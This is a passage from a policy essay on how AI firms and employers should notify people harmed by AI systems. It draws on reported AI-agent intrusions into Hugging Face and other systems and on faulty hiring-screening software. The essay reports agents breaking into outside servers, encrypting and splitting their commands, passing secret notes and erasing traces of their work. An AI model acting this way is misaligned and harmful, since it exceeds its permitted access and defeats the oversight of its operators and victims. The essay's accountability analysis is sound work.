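A firm does not know which day an agent will enter another organisation's systems, so in practice it would have to search each day's logs within a week. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would have been due on 19 July and arrived a day late. Anthropic's notice of the April incident would have been due by 8 May at the latest, so it was at least 80 days late.

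Telling an organisation within seven days looks feasible for a large AI firm. Only 6 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had involved an intrusion, so people could not find them by reading transcripts one at a time. Anthropic used AI to search the transcripts and had its results in about two days. In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), Delangue called analysing agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" and said he wasn't sure why leading firms did not do it.

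The fourth case shows why the law would also need a defence for honest mistakes. A firm that searches properly and still misses something should owe notice within a day of finding it, without a penalty for the earlier silence. Whether Anthropic would qualify is debatable. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but the July incidents had just shown that such a belief could be wrong, so it had good reason to include runs it believed were offline in its search. But a more thorough search would have delayed the notices that went out on 27 July. It would have been best to do the quick search first and the wider one straight afterwards.

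"Discovery" needs a definition too. OpenAI knew in early July that agents had taken over one of its internal servers, but it did not know that they would reach Hugging Face. The one-day period should start when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect that an agent has entered somebody else's system, even if they are unsure whose. If it started only once they were certain, a firm could keep investigating while the other organisation's passwords stayed in use.

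### Whether any law required the notice

Probably no law expressly required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the organisations whose systems their agents entered. Data-breach laws mainly bind whoever holds the data, which in these cases was the victim. Under the GDPR, for example, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to a regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue described the report by Hugging Face, which had suffered an intrusion, as "kind of like a mandatory disclosure".

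Schneier asks why US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. That law punishes unauthorised access but does not require anyone to warn the victim, and a firm that fears prosecution has a reason to disclose less.

AI laws come closer, but they require reports to officials. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A regulator can pass such a report on, but the victim has no right to it. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for the breach, so even this reporting duty may not have applied.

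Voluntary plans leave a similar gap. OpenAI now aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes when monitoring picks up worrying behaviour. For outsiders, it plans to settle who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate", with no deadline. Delangue has called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by agents, though he mainly wanted everyone to be able to learn from them. The victim should receive a private notice before any public disclosure, and that notice can include details that would be dangerous to publish.

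### What to send in the first day

The first message should be short enough for a tired engineer to act on at night. In the agent case, the AI firm might tell the supplier that an agent entered a named server at 02:14 on 3 March, copied two listed files and installed a program in a given folder. The firm should also give the program's fingerprint, the address to which it sends data and a staffed telephone number, and say whether the agent is still running.

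The message should identify any passwords or keys that the agent took, because the owner urgently needs to replace them and can do so quickly. The firm need only give the account name and last few characters of each, which are enough for the owner to find the right one. Emailing working keys in full would leak them again.

The notice should also cover what the firm doesn't yet know. The list of files may be incomplete on the first day, and a supplier that thinks it is complete might stop looking too soon.

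### What to send later

Within about a week, the firm should hand over the part of the log that concerns the recipient, in order and in readable form. Hugging Face had to decode most of the agents' commands because the agents had split them up and encrypted them. The firm that ran the agents could more easily supply the plain commands or the keys. It should also offer a person who can explain the entries and an AI model that doesn't block requests to analyse attack code. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models, but by then Hugging Face had done much of the analysis with another model.

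Unlike an army that has fired a shell, an AI firm may end up holding the other side's property. According to OpenAI's timeline, a private 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face's platform reached OpenAI's research systems. A firm in this position has to tell the owner what copies it has, restrict access to them, and delete them once the owner agrees, but not before, because they show what the agent took. Losey, in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, similarly argues that security teams will need to preserve the logs and be able to defend them.

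Early accounts will contain errors. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face "quietly updated" its account to make clear that what had been hacked was something a customer was running on Modal, not Modal itself. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends such corrections as long as they are dated, since readers can then see what changed. If the notice was private, the firm should also send each correction to everyone who received the earlier version, because they may already have rebuilt the wrong server.

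### Through whom

The notice should go straight to the organisation's security staff. A large company normally publishes an address for such reports, but a small supplier may have only a general inbox. A message claiming that a famous firm's AI has broken into the supplier's server also looks very much like a scam. The recipient needs a way to check the notice, such as a reference number it can confirm by calling the AI firm's published phone number.

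The AI firm should also send a copy of the notice to the national computer emergency response team, the public body that handles cyberattacks in many countries. If the organisation does not answer within a day, that team could take over. It may already have a contact there, and a call from it is easier to believe. The team acts as a go-between, as UN peacekeepers did between Israel and Lebanon, but the AI firm should write to the organisation directly without waiting for the team.

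### Victims who cannot be identified

Anthropic must have had some trace of the 15 systems to count them, though perhaps not enough to identify their owners. If the trace is an internet address, the hosting company or internet provider behind it can forward a message without naming its customer. This will not reach everyone, since providers reassign addresses and may keep records for only a short time.

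For the rest, the firm has to publish a notice giving the package's name, its fingerprint, the hour when it was available and a description of what it stole. PyPI already does something similar. After attackers inserted harmful code into two established packages in an unrelated case, PyPI (2026) and the packages' maintainers published notices that named both packages, so anyone could check whether they had installed them.

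Disclosing a package that is no longer in the registry carries little risk of helping attackers, because nobody else can install it from there. If the agent has left a working way into many servers, the firm should withhold the details that would let others find it until the known owners have had a few days to close it. The firm can publish the fingerprint immediately, because it helps people search their own machines and reveals almost nothing about anyone else's.

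### Tracing an agent to its operator

In July, Hugging Face had the opposite problem from Anthropic's. It knew who the victim was but could not name the operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes a remedy in which each running instance of an AI system would have an identifier linked to information about it. This is meant to help, among others, an investigator who does not know whom to investigate and a person who needs somebody to shut down a malfunctioning system.

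For an AI agent, the identifier could be a random number, sent with the AI firm's name in every request the agent makes. The supplier would find both in its own server log. Only the AI firm could link the number to its customer, the haulage company, so the supplier would learn whom to call without learning who the customer was or what else the customer's agents had done.

An identifier attached to an agent's traffic would work best for agents that enter a server by mistake while doing an ordinary job. It would probably have failed at Hugging Face. The agents used somebody else's machine as their base, so an identifier attached to traffic leaving OpenAI would have been lost there unless that machine passed it on. They also tried to remove traces of their work. An identifier that the agent has to supply works only if the agent is willing to supply it, so the firm's network should add it, out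 of the agent's reach. Somebody who runs a downloaded model at home can leave it out.

Accidental identifiers were more useful. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, which also helped the Swarm traces investigators connect the links with the attack. A public register of the server names and internet addresses that AI firms use for their agents, with a contact for each, would let a victim look up such an identifier on the first day.

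Victims could also ask AI firms whether one of their agents was responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. If that announcement had obliged every large AI firm to search its logs for connections to Hugging Face within two days, OpenAI would have had to look by 18 July. Instead, it first asked about its own data and found the link on 20 July. The victim could send the times and fingerprints of the attack through the national response team, so that it would not have to reveal its weaknesses to a dozen companies. Such requests would take the firms some work, and the team would have to reject frivolous ones. The search would also find nothing if the agent ran on a machine that keeps no log.

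## Telling people who do not know an AI system affected them

Hugging Face's staff saw the attack on the company, so it could announce that an unknown agent had attacked it, but a job applicant who gets a polite rejection email sees nothing unusual. In the hiring case, the system rejects 160,000 applicants a year, about 4,000 of them wrongly. Someone has to identify those 4,000 people before they can be told that the system affected them.

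### Finding some of the 4,000

Recruiters could re-read every rejected application. At five minutes each, this would take about 13,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people. Searches that take less time find fewer people, as the table shows.

| Search | Applications checked | Wrongly rejected people found | Checks per person found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read every rejection | 160,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
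| Re-read those just below the cut-off score | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| Re-read whenever an applicant asks | 8,200 | 400 | about 20 |
| Re-score applications hit by a known fault | 1,000 | 60 | about 17 |

The second row assumes that 10 per cent of the rejected applicants scored just below the cut-off, and that this group includes half of those wrongly rejected. The third assumes that 10 per cent of the wrongly rejected applicants and 5 per cent of the other rejected applicants ask for a review. The last row covers the March software version that misread employment dates written in words.

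Re-reading the applications that scored just below the cut-off would miss some of the worst mistakes, even though it looks like the most efficient check. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes screening software as a series of stages. The first, parsing, extracts facts such as dates and job titles from a CV. Later stages compare those facts with the job description, score the applicant and draw up a shortlist. Parsing remains difficult because people lay out their CVs in so many ways. If the software loses ten years of someone's experience at this stage, the later stages work normally on the wrong facts and produce a score far below the cut-off. Only a search for that fault, or a request from the applicant, is likely to identify that person.

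The three cheaper searches together would find at most 2,460 of the 4,000 people, and fewer if they overlap, so a duty to notify people can't guarantee that everyone the system wronged will be told.

### Three kinds of notice

An employer can tell applicants about the system at three times. Before using it, the employer can give them notice that an AI system will assess them. After a decision, the employer can give them notice of what the system did in their case. If the employer or the software company later finds a mistake, the employer can send a fault notice to the particular applicants affected by the mistake.

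The fault notice is the closest to the handover in Protocol V, because it gives a record of what happened to someone who can still act on it. It also depends on the other two. Applicants who never knew about the software may mistake a fault notice for a scam. Those who have seen what the software recorded about them may discover the fault themselves.

### Before use

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. Job applicants are not yet workers, so Article 26(11) matters more to them. It requires deployers to inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, Article 26(11) sets no deadline for this notice and doesn't list what it must contain, so one sentence in a job advertisement might be enough.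 Both duties start on 2 December 2027.

The GDPR already requires something similar, but only for decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Under Article 13, an organisation that collects a person's data must tell them at that point about any such decision-making and give them meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. The preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example, so job applicants in the EU who are screened this way should have been getting this notice since May 2018.

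Having a recruiter approve each rejection may not exempt an employer from the duty if the recruiter simply accepts an AI system's score. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score.

Under a law in force since 1 January 2026, an employer in the US state of Illinois commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI in decisions such as promotion or dismissal without giving notice. It is not entirely clear whether the law also protects job applicants. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) quotes a duty to notify "an employee" and notes that the bill does not explicitly apply to applicants. The law firm Seyfarth says the law requires notice to both applicants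 and employees.

The state gave its civil rights agency the power to settle such details. In *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026), the Illinois Department of Human Rights announced draft rules on when and how employers must give notice. The draft would have required employers to explain how they use the technology and what kinds of data it uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Seyfarth reported that the department had temporarily withdrawn the draft by 8 June, less than a month after publishing it. Employers still had to give notice, but the draft's more detailed requirements did not apply.

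### After a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but only if the affected person asks and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In hiring, the deployer is the employer, which may know little about the software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* warns that when suppliers of the underlying model withhold technical information, the deployer may struggle to oversee the system, and applicants bear the consequences.

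Sources disagree about whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. Mahale treats it as having applied since 2 August 2026, because the amending law postponed other parts of the Act but not Article 86. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the right's practical reach follows the delayed timetable for high-risk systems.

The second view looks stronger. The rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Article 111 also exempts older designs from the whole Act, not just its logging rules. Taken literally, this excludes every private hiring system now in use unless its design later changes significantly. An applicant can still cite Article 86 in a letter to an employer, but cannot count on a court to enforce it.

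For now, the GDPR is the better route. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. If a machine alone made a decision about them, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 generally entitles them to contest the decision and have a person review it.

According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), scholars disagree about whether these provisions give people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. The Court of Justice moved towards the fuller reading in February 2025, in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

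Such a request could be very effective for the applicant who wrote dates in words. The employer might reply that the system scored the application 61 against a cut-off of 65 and found no previous work experience. The employer's staff might see nothing odd in that, but an applicant with ten years' experience would spot the error immediately. Any notice after a decision should therefore include the information the software extracted from the application, as well as the score.

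All of these rights depend on the applicant thinking to ask. EU law on online platforms shows that people can be notified without asking, and told more than that a machine was involved. When a hosting service removes a user's post or suspends an account, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires it to send that user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions must preserve, the statement must include the facts relied on, the legal or contractual ground, whether the service used automated means, and how to seek redress. The paper describes this as the most developed existing example of a record for each decision with prescribed contents.

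Platforms also send copies without personal data to a European Commission database, where researchers can compare them. Studies cited in *Record Sufficiency* found that platforms differ widely in what they submit, so a standard form does not guarantee comparable answers. Rejection emails could still follow the same model, and an employer that already sends 160,000 of them would need to add only a few lines to each.

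Disclosure rules are somewhat further along for credit than for hiring. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants when they relied on automated processing. In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the federal consumer regulator once interpreted this rule as barring lenders from using a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a refusal. The regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but lenders must still give specific reasons. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions more generally from 1 January 2027.

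### After a fault

Suppose again that the software company discovers in October that its March version misread dates. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 20 will require a provider whose system falls short of the Act's requirements to correct it and inform the deployers. Article 26(5) will require an employer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. A serious enough fault will also require an incident report to the authority. None of these provisions requires anyone to tell the 60 people who lost a chance at a job because of the fault.

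The GDPR has a similar gap. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, which gives the employer a reason to correct the dates in its files. Article 19 requires the employer to pass the correction on to anyone it has shared the data with. The employer could correct an applicant's file and inform a recruitment agency that has a copy without ever telling the applicant.

| Provision | Before use | After a decision | After a fault | Applies from |
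|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers and their representatives | No | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Yes | No | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | On request | No | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice |
| GDPR, Articles 13, 15 and 22 | If a machine decides alone | On request | No | 25 May 2018 |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Employees, and probably applicants | No | No | 1 January 2026 |

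A court can sometimes make a firm tell people that an AI system affected them, but the notice could come years after the decision. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws that qualified bodies, such as consumer organisations, can enforce through representative actions. If a firm loses or settles such a case, the EU directive on these actions requires the court to make the firm inform the consumers concerned at its own expense. A rejected borrower would count as a consumer, but a rejected job applicant may not.

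### Registers as warning signs

Protocol V also protects people who have no access to the records, because the party in control of the land can put up signs and fences. A public register of AI systems has a similar purpose. Under Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act, providers must register most high-risk systems listed in Annex III in an EU database before selling them. The public will be able to search the database, except for a restricted section on uses such as policing and border control.

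The register would help little in the hiring case, because public authorities have to register their use of a system but private employers don't. An applicant could find out that a software company sells a screening system, but not that the employer who turned them down had bought it.

Some governments already run their own registers, which have filled slowly. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only about 22 (5 per cent) of the 433 AI systems that central government organisations had reported to it were in the national algorithm register. The UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the government's algorithm register held 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after ministers had made its use mandatory for central departments. Both registers have grown since.

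Neither figure measures how many affected people look at the registers, and probably few do. A warning sign works because it stands where people walk, but people search a register only if they already suspect an algorithm was used, and most rejected applicants don't. Journalists, unions and researchers are more likely to read the registers. Employers could make a register useful to applicants by linking to the relevant entry from the job advertisement and the rejection email.

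### What breach notices add

Firms already have to tell people about some data breaches, a kind of harm that those affected are unlikely to discover for themselves. When a breach is likely to put people at high risk, Article 34 of the GDPR requires the organisation to tell them, in plain language and without undue delay, what happened, the likely consequences, what it is doing about them, and whom to contact.

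This duty goes further than Article 4 of Protocol V in three ways. The organisation must notify the individuals at risk directly, whereas under the Protocol they depend on the party in control of their land to inform them. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the organisation must make a public announcement or find an equally effective way to inform them. And a regulator can order the notice if the organisation wrongly decides not to give it, whereas a state under the Protocol initially decides for itself whether its reasons for not complying are valid.

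However, it doesn't cover the March fault. The GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access. Nobody broke into the hiring system or leaked the applications; the software misread them while working as built.

There is some evidence that breach notices reduce harm. American states adopted notification laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could compare states with and without them. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent. The effect is modest, and some of it may come from firms improving their security to avoid having to send embarrassing letters. It would be good for firms that sell hiring software to have a similar incentive.

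Many people do not know that a data breach has affected them. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Now I'm a bit angry*, showed 413 people the known breaches that had exposed their email addresses, and the participants had been unaware of 74 per cent of them. This shows that breach notification can fail badly to inform people, though it doesn't prove that they ignored the notices they received, since some of the firms may never have sent one.

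People respond better when a notice includes an offer they can easily accept. In a RAND survey by Ablon and colleagues (2016), *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, 62 per cent of those who recalled a notice said they had accepted free credit monitoring. The figure relies on people's memories and probably leaves out those who threw the letter away unread. Still, a fault notice in hiring should also include an offer, ideally one people can accept just by replying.

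### What pesticide records add

Farmers in the EU have a duty that resembles Protocol V more closely, because they must record what they spread over land. Article 67 of Regulation 1107/2009 requires professional users of pesticides to keep records, for at least three years, of the product's name, the time and dose of each application, and the area and crop treated. They must give this information to the competent authority on request. Third parties "such as the drinking water industry, retailers or residents" can ask the authority for access.

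Article 67 fixes what the records must contain and how long they must be kept, whereas Protocol V leaves their contents to a voluntary annex and sets no retention period. Article 67 also explicitly lets residents request information. A family that wants to know what a neighbour sprayed beside its garden can ask the authority instead of confronting the neighbour. The family doesn't have to show that it plans to clean up the field, as a clearance organisation must under the Protocol. The authority grants access under the applicable national and EU law, so the answer may vary by country.

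An applicant would benefit from the same route. Someone who hopes to apply to the employer again may not want to be known there for questioning rejections. If they could ask an authority which system the employer used in March, and whether anyone has since reported a fault in it, the employer would not need to learn their name.

The main weakness of Article 67 is that nobody has to tell the residents anything. They have to notice the spraying, or at least wonder about it, before they can ask for the records, and a tractor is much easier to notice than an AI hiring system. An authority that collects records only when someone asks will also miss problems that nobody asks about. A similar right of access for AI would therefore be a useful addition to fault notices but a poor replacement for them.

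People also need an authority to ask. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Member states were supposed to designate these authorities by August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a review from mid-2026, lists only five member states that had notified the Commission of the single point of contact that people can approach. Notifications from three more were awaiting final adoption in those countries.

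### What a fault notice could contain

A workable duty would borrow from both laws. The software company would tell every employer that used the faulty version, as Article 20 will already require in many cases. The employer would then have perhaps 30 days to search its log, re-score the applications and write to the people affected. The deadline needs to be short because some vacancies may still be open.

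In the March example, the employer could write that its software had misread the applicant's employment dates and treated the applicant as having no experience. It could add that a recruiter had now read the application and would have taken it further. The employer should say whether the job is still open and, if it isn't, offer to consider the applicant for the next suitable one. It should attach the record of the original decision and explain where the applicant can complain and by what date. It should not ask the applicant to apply again.

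If the employer no longer has the applications, it could make a public announcement, as under Article 34 of the GDPR, inviting anyone who applied in March and wrote dates in words to get in touch. The announcement would reach fewer people, but those who saw it could tell from their own CVs whether it applied to them.

### Notice fatigue

People who get too many notices stop reading them. Someone who applies for 50 jobs in a year could receive 50 messages about AI before employers use it on their applications and nearly as many after rejection, and most will contain nothing they can act on. This is a good objection to separate emails, but a much weaker one to a short paragraph in a rejection email that the employer has to send anyway, since a person who ignores the paragraph is no worse off than before.

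Fault notices would be rare enough to stand out. If an employer receives 200,000 applications a year and finds ten faults, each affecting 60 applications, it sends 600 notices, or 3 for every 1,000 applications. Someone who makes 50 applications to employers like this has about a one in seven chance of getting a fault notice that year.

Cautious employers might send fault notices to everybody. To prevent this, a law could require an individual notice only when the employer can identify a group in which at least one person in 20 was probably wronged. The 1,000 March applicants whose dates were in words would qualify, at about 1 in 17, although it would be better to re-score them first and write only to the 60 who were probably wronged. The 160,000 people the system rejects in a year would not qualify, at 1 in 40. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, and regulators should adjust it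 when they see how people respond.

### Cost, claims and gaming

Emails cost almost nothing, and re-scoring 1,000 applications costs little more. Answering the 8,200 requests in the earlier table would take longer, but at five minutes each the reading would take about 680 hours, less than half of one recruiter's working year. The employer's main worry is likely to be compensation, since each fault notice is close to an admission. The prospect of claims also gives employers a reason not to look for faults. A law could weaken that reason by reducing penalties for employers that find and report a fault themselves, while still letting applicants claim for what they lost.

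Applicants might also learn to game the system. Chappidi and colleagues make a related point that employees may change their behaviour once they find out what monitoring software measures. Some gaming would do no harm. If applicants learn that the software cannot read dates in words, they will write them in figures, and the employer will get a more accurate view of their experience. Telling applicants exactly which phrases raise the score would be a worse idea, but a fault notice doesn't need to include that.

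### Harm that shows up only in totals

The objection that some harm has no identifiable victims is harder to answer. Suppose 40,000 of the employer's applicants are over 50, and the system passes 16 per cent of them on to a recruiter, compared with 21 per cent of the others. If older applicants had passed at the same rate as the others, another 2,000 would have reached a recruiter. The gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because the two groups may have applied for different jobs. But even if an investigation ruled out that explanation, nobody could say which 2,000 of the 33,600 rejected older applicants should have passed.

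A clearance team that knows a field contains shells, but not where they are, marks the whole field. The employer could likewise write to all 33,600, explain that the system had put applicants of their age at a disadvantage, and offer a second reading to anyone who wants one. At about 1 in 17, this group would meet the suggested threshold.

The Dutch government took this kind of approach with student grants. Officials had used a risk profile to help choose which students to check for fraud, and it indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. In November 2024 the government set aside 61 million euros to compensate more than 10,000 current and former students. It is easier to repay everyone in a group than to give them all a job, because there may be only one job. But the case shows that a government can provide a remedy without first working out which people a fairer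 system would not have checked.

Somebody has to look for such gaps, and the employer may prefer not to. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, for systems outside the high-risk category, the article expressly creates no obligation to do so. A duty to send fault notices therefore has to be combined with the regular figures for the regulator.

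### Notifying a representative body instead

When a group is too large or too loosely defined for individual notices, the employer could notify a body that acts for the people in it. An equality body, which handles discrimination complaints, has staff who can interpret a difference of five percentage points, and it may already have complaints about the same software from elsewhere. The AI Act required member states to list, by November 2024, the public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under Article 73(7), a market surveillance authority that receives a report of a serious incident involving those rights must inform the listed authorities.

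The notice to an equality body should give the fault, the software version, the dates and the number of applicants affected in each group, but it doesn't need to name them. The body could then ask the regulator to investigate, publish a warning that reaches applicants the employer can no longer contact, or support a test case. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can also authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked.

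A representative body has limited time, however, and will put some cases ahead of others. A group with a strong organisation behind it may get attention sooner than people who write their dates in an unusual way. If the employer knows who the 60 March applicants are, it should write to them directly and copy in the equality body only if the fault might have affected one group more than others. Notifying the body alone is best kept for cases where the employer cannot narrow down who lost out.

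## Deciding what may be withheld, and forcing disclosure

The employer decides what a fault notice contains. The applicant may want more, such as the whole log entry or the method used to score the CV, and the employer or the software company may refuse. Armies get similar requests about their munitions, and Article 4 of Protocol V lets them withhold information to protect their "legitimate security interests".

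### How states use the security exception

In practice, the state that holds the record decides what the security exception covers. One government expert at the ICRC's 2012 meeting noted that, although the session was about "information requirements", states would choose the type and detail of the data themselves. Experts from two states said that their armed forces had no general "red flag" for particular kinds of data and looked at each request separately. Participants recognised that some circumstances, such as an ongoing investigation, could rule out a release. An investigation may concern the army's own mistakes, so it fits poorly under a security exception. An AI firm could similarly withhold its deployment records for as long as it says it is still investigating.

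The most contentious information concerns fuses. The Technical Annex lists methods of safe disposal among the information to release, but a government expert called this item somewhat controversial because certain states do not want to reveal how their fuses work or how to deactivate them. His own government thought parties should be prepared to release the information.

Lieutenant Colonel Bolton explained that the United States treats "render safe" procedures, which disarm a bomb so that a team can move it, as a matter for governments because the information is sensitive. An enemy who knows how to disarm a weapon can defeat it in the next war. The United States does not consider the procedures for destroying a bomb where it lies sensitive. A clearance organisation can therefore learn how to blow up a bomb in an empty field, but perhaps not how to remove one from beside a hospital.

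Classification can delay disclosure even when nobody objects to sharing the information. One government expert said his country's military would share entries from a classified weapons database in response to humanitarian requests, but only after declassifying them. Another said that classification was the only obstacle to prompt sharing in his country, and that information on immediate hazards was released as soon as possible.

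### Sharing the danger without the secret

That exception for immediate hazards is the simplest way to handle the problem. A state can warn a team that a fuse may go off days after impact and keep the timer's design secret. This protects residents and does the state almost no harm, but the bomb stays in place wherever the team cannot safely blow it up.

A clearance specialist at the meeting suggested that a state unwilling to share details of its fuses could send its own disposal team, which would keep the details within its army. But the affected country would have to let the team in, and it is hard to imagine Lebanon admitting Israeli engineers in August 2006. The team would also take its knowledge home, whereas information on fuses helps local organisations build their own skills.

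The state can instead share the details with a few trusted recipients. Lieutenant Colonel Sonnex said that Britain usually passed information on bilaterally, to a recipient that might be a British government team, another government or a charity. Sweden runs a database for identifying and disarming munitions, which 14 states were using in 2012. One clearance specialist asked whether the parties to the Convention should set up a formal mechanism for sensitive data, but government experts from two states thought the existing arrangements were sufficient. That may be true for organisations that already have the right contacts, but a new local organisation has no procedure for becoming a recipient.

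### Trade secrets

AI firms have their own reasons for secrecy, some better than others. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The formula behind a hiring score can meet that definition. Suppose the score is a starting value plus five facts about the applicant, each multiplied by its own weight. The formula then has six unknown numbers, and a rival could usually solve for them using the exact facts and scores of six applicants. Modern screening systems are far more complicated, so copying one would take many more applicants, but the software company's worry has some basis.

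It doesn't justify refusing an applicant everything. The facts the software extracted came from the applicant's own CV, and a single score reveals very little. The employer can provide a summary of one decision, with the facts used, the score, the main reason for it and a change that would have produced a different result. For the applicant who wrote dates in words, the summary might show that ten years of employment would have taken the score over the cut-off, which would expose the mistake without revealing any weights.

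In the agent case, the AI firm may want to protect the hidden instructions it gives its agent. The supplier can delete the program without them, so the firm can leave them out of the log. The firm has a much weaker claim to secrecy over the program itself, because installing a program on a stranger's server, where the owner can read it, is not a reasonable step to keep it secret.

### Other people's privacy

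An applicant who suspects discrimination will want to see how the system treated other people, but their applications are private. Removing names helps protect their privacy in a pool of 200,000 applications, but less so when 12 people applied for one specialist post, because they may recognise one another from a few career details. A regulator with access to the full entries and a duty of confidentiality can compare how applicants were treated and report only the result.

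The supplier, by contrast, can clean its server without knowing which employee of the haulage company started the agent. It may need the haulage company's name to bring a claim, and the employee's evidence if the claim goes to trial. The firm can leave the employee's name out of the first notice and let a court decide later whether to require it.

Careless redaction can make a log useless as evidence. Janssen's argument about legal categories and links between events applies here, because lawyers often black out these details. If the firm removes every file name and recipient, nobody can tell whether the file the agent read at 02:16 is the one it sent out at 02:20. The firm should replace each name with a code and use the same code throughout, so that the entries become "read file 17, customer data" and "sent file 17 to address 4". Janssen also warns that a record with the right structure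 may still be incomplete or wrongly labelled. Someone outside the firm therefore needs the power to compare the redacted version with the original.

A firm that has other reasons to refuse disclosure can cite privacy to present its own interest as its users' interest. If it doesn't offer a version of the disclosure that would protect those users, privacy is probably not its main concern.

### Logs that would teach an attack

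A log of a break-in can show others how to carry out another. Publishing the locations of large minefields that contain only anti-tank mines carries a similar risk. A clearance specialist at the ICRC's meeting said that states would not publish them, because people could dig up the mines and reuse the explosive.

This is a strong reason not to publish the agent's log, but a poor one for keeping it from the supplier, who cannot fix the weakness in its own server without knowing what it is. If the same weakness exists in software that thousands of companies use, the AI firm should also tell the maker of that software. Publication can wait until the maker has released a fix and companies have had time to install it.

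The firm has a better case for withholding the exact wording or sequence of steps that led its agent to break in. Someone could use these to make other agents do the same, and the supplier does not need them. An authority should still be able to inspect them, because otherwise nobody outside the firm could check whether it had fixed the cause.

| Reason for refusing | What the firm can keep back | What it should still release | How |
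|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Formula, exact weights, hidden instructions | The facts used, the score, and what would have changed the result | A summary of one decision, with the formula open to an authority |
| Other people's privacy | Names and identifying details of others | The requester's own entry, and the links between events | Redaction with consistent codes, with the originals open to an authority or court |
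| Teaching an attack | The method, from the public until a repair exists, and the steps that misled the agent | Everything the agent did on the victim's systems, to the victim | Sharing with a trusted circle, then delayed publication |

Just as a state can send its own disposal team, the AI firm could also offer to send engineers to remove the program. But a supplier whose server the firm's agent has just broken into may not want to give the firm access again.

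### When the holder refuses

None of these measures helps if the record holder refuses to use them. An affected state has no tribunal under Protocol V that can order the other side to hand over a record, and farmers and clearance organisations have no claim under it. Lebanon and the UN could only keep asking Israel for its strike data.

People affected by AI systems are in a better position in at least some cases, because courts can order a private firm to produce evidence and can make it pay if it doesn't. In Europe, a recent ruling on credit scores and a new law on defective products have strengthened those powers.

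### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score that indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

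The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new. CK challenged that decision before another court. That court's expert concluded that she needed the personal data used, the formula, the value given to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

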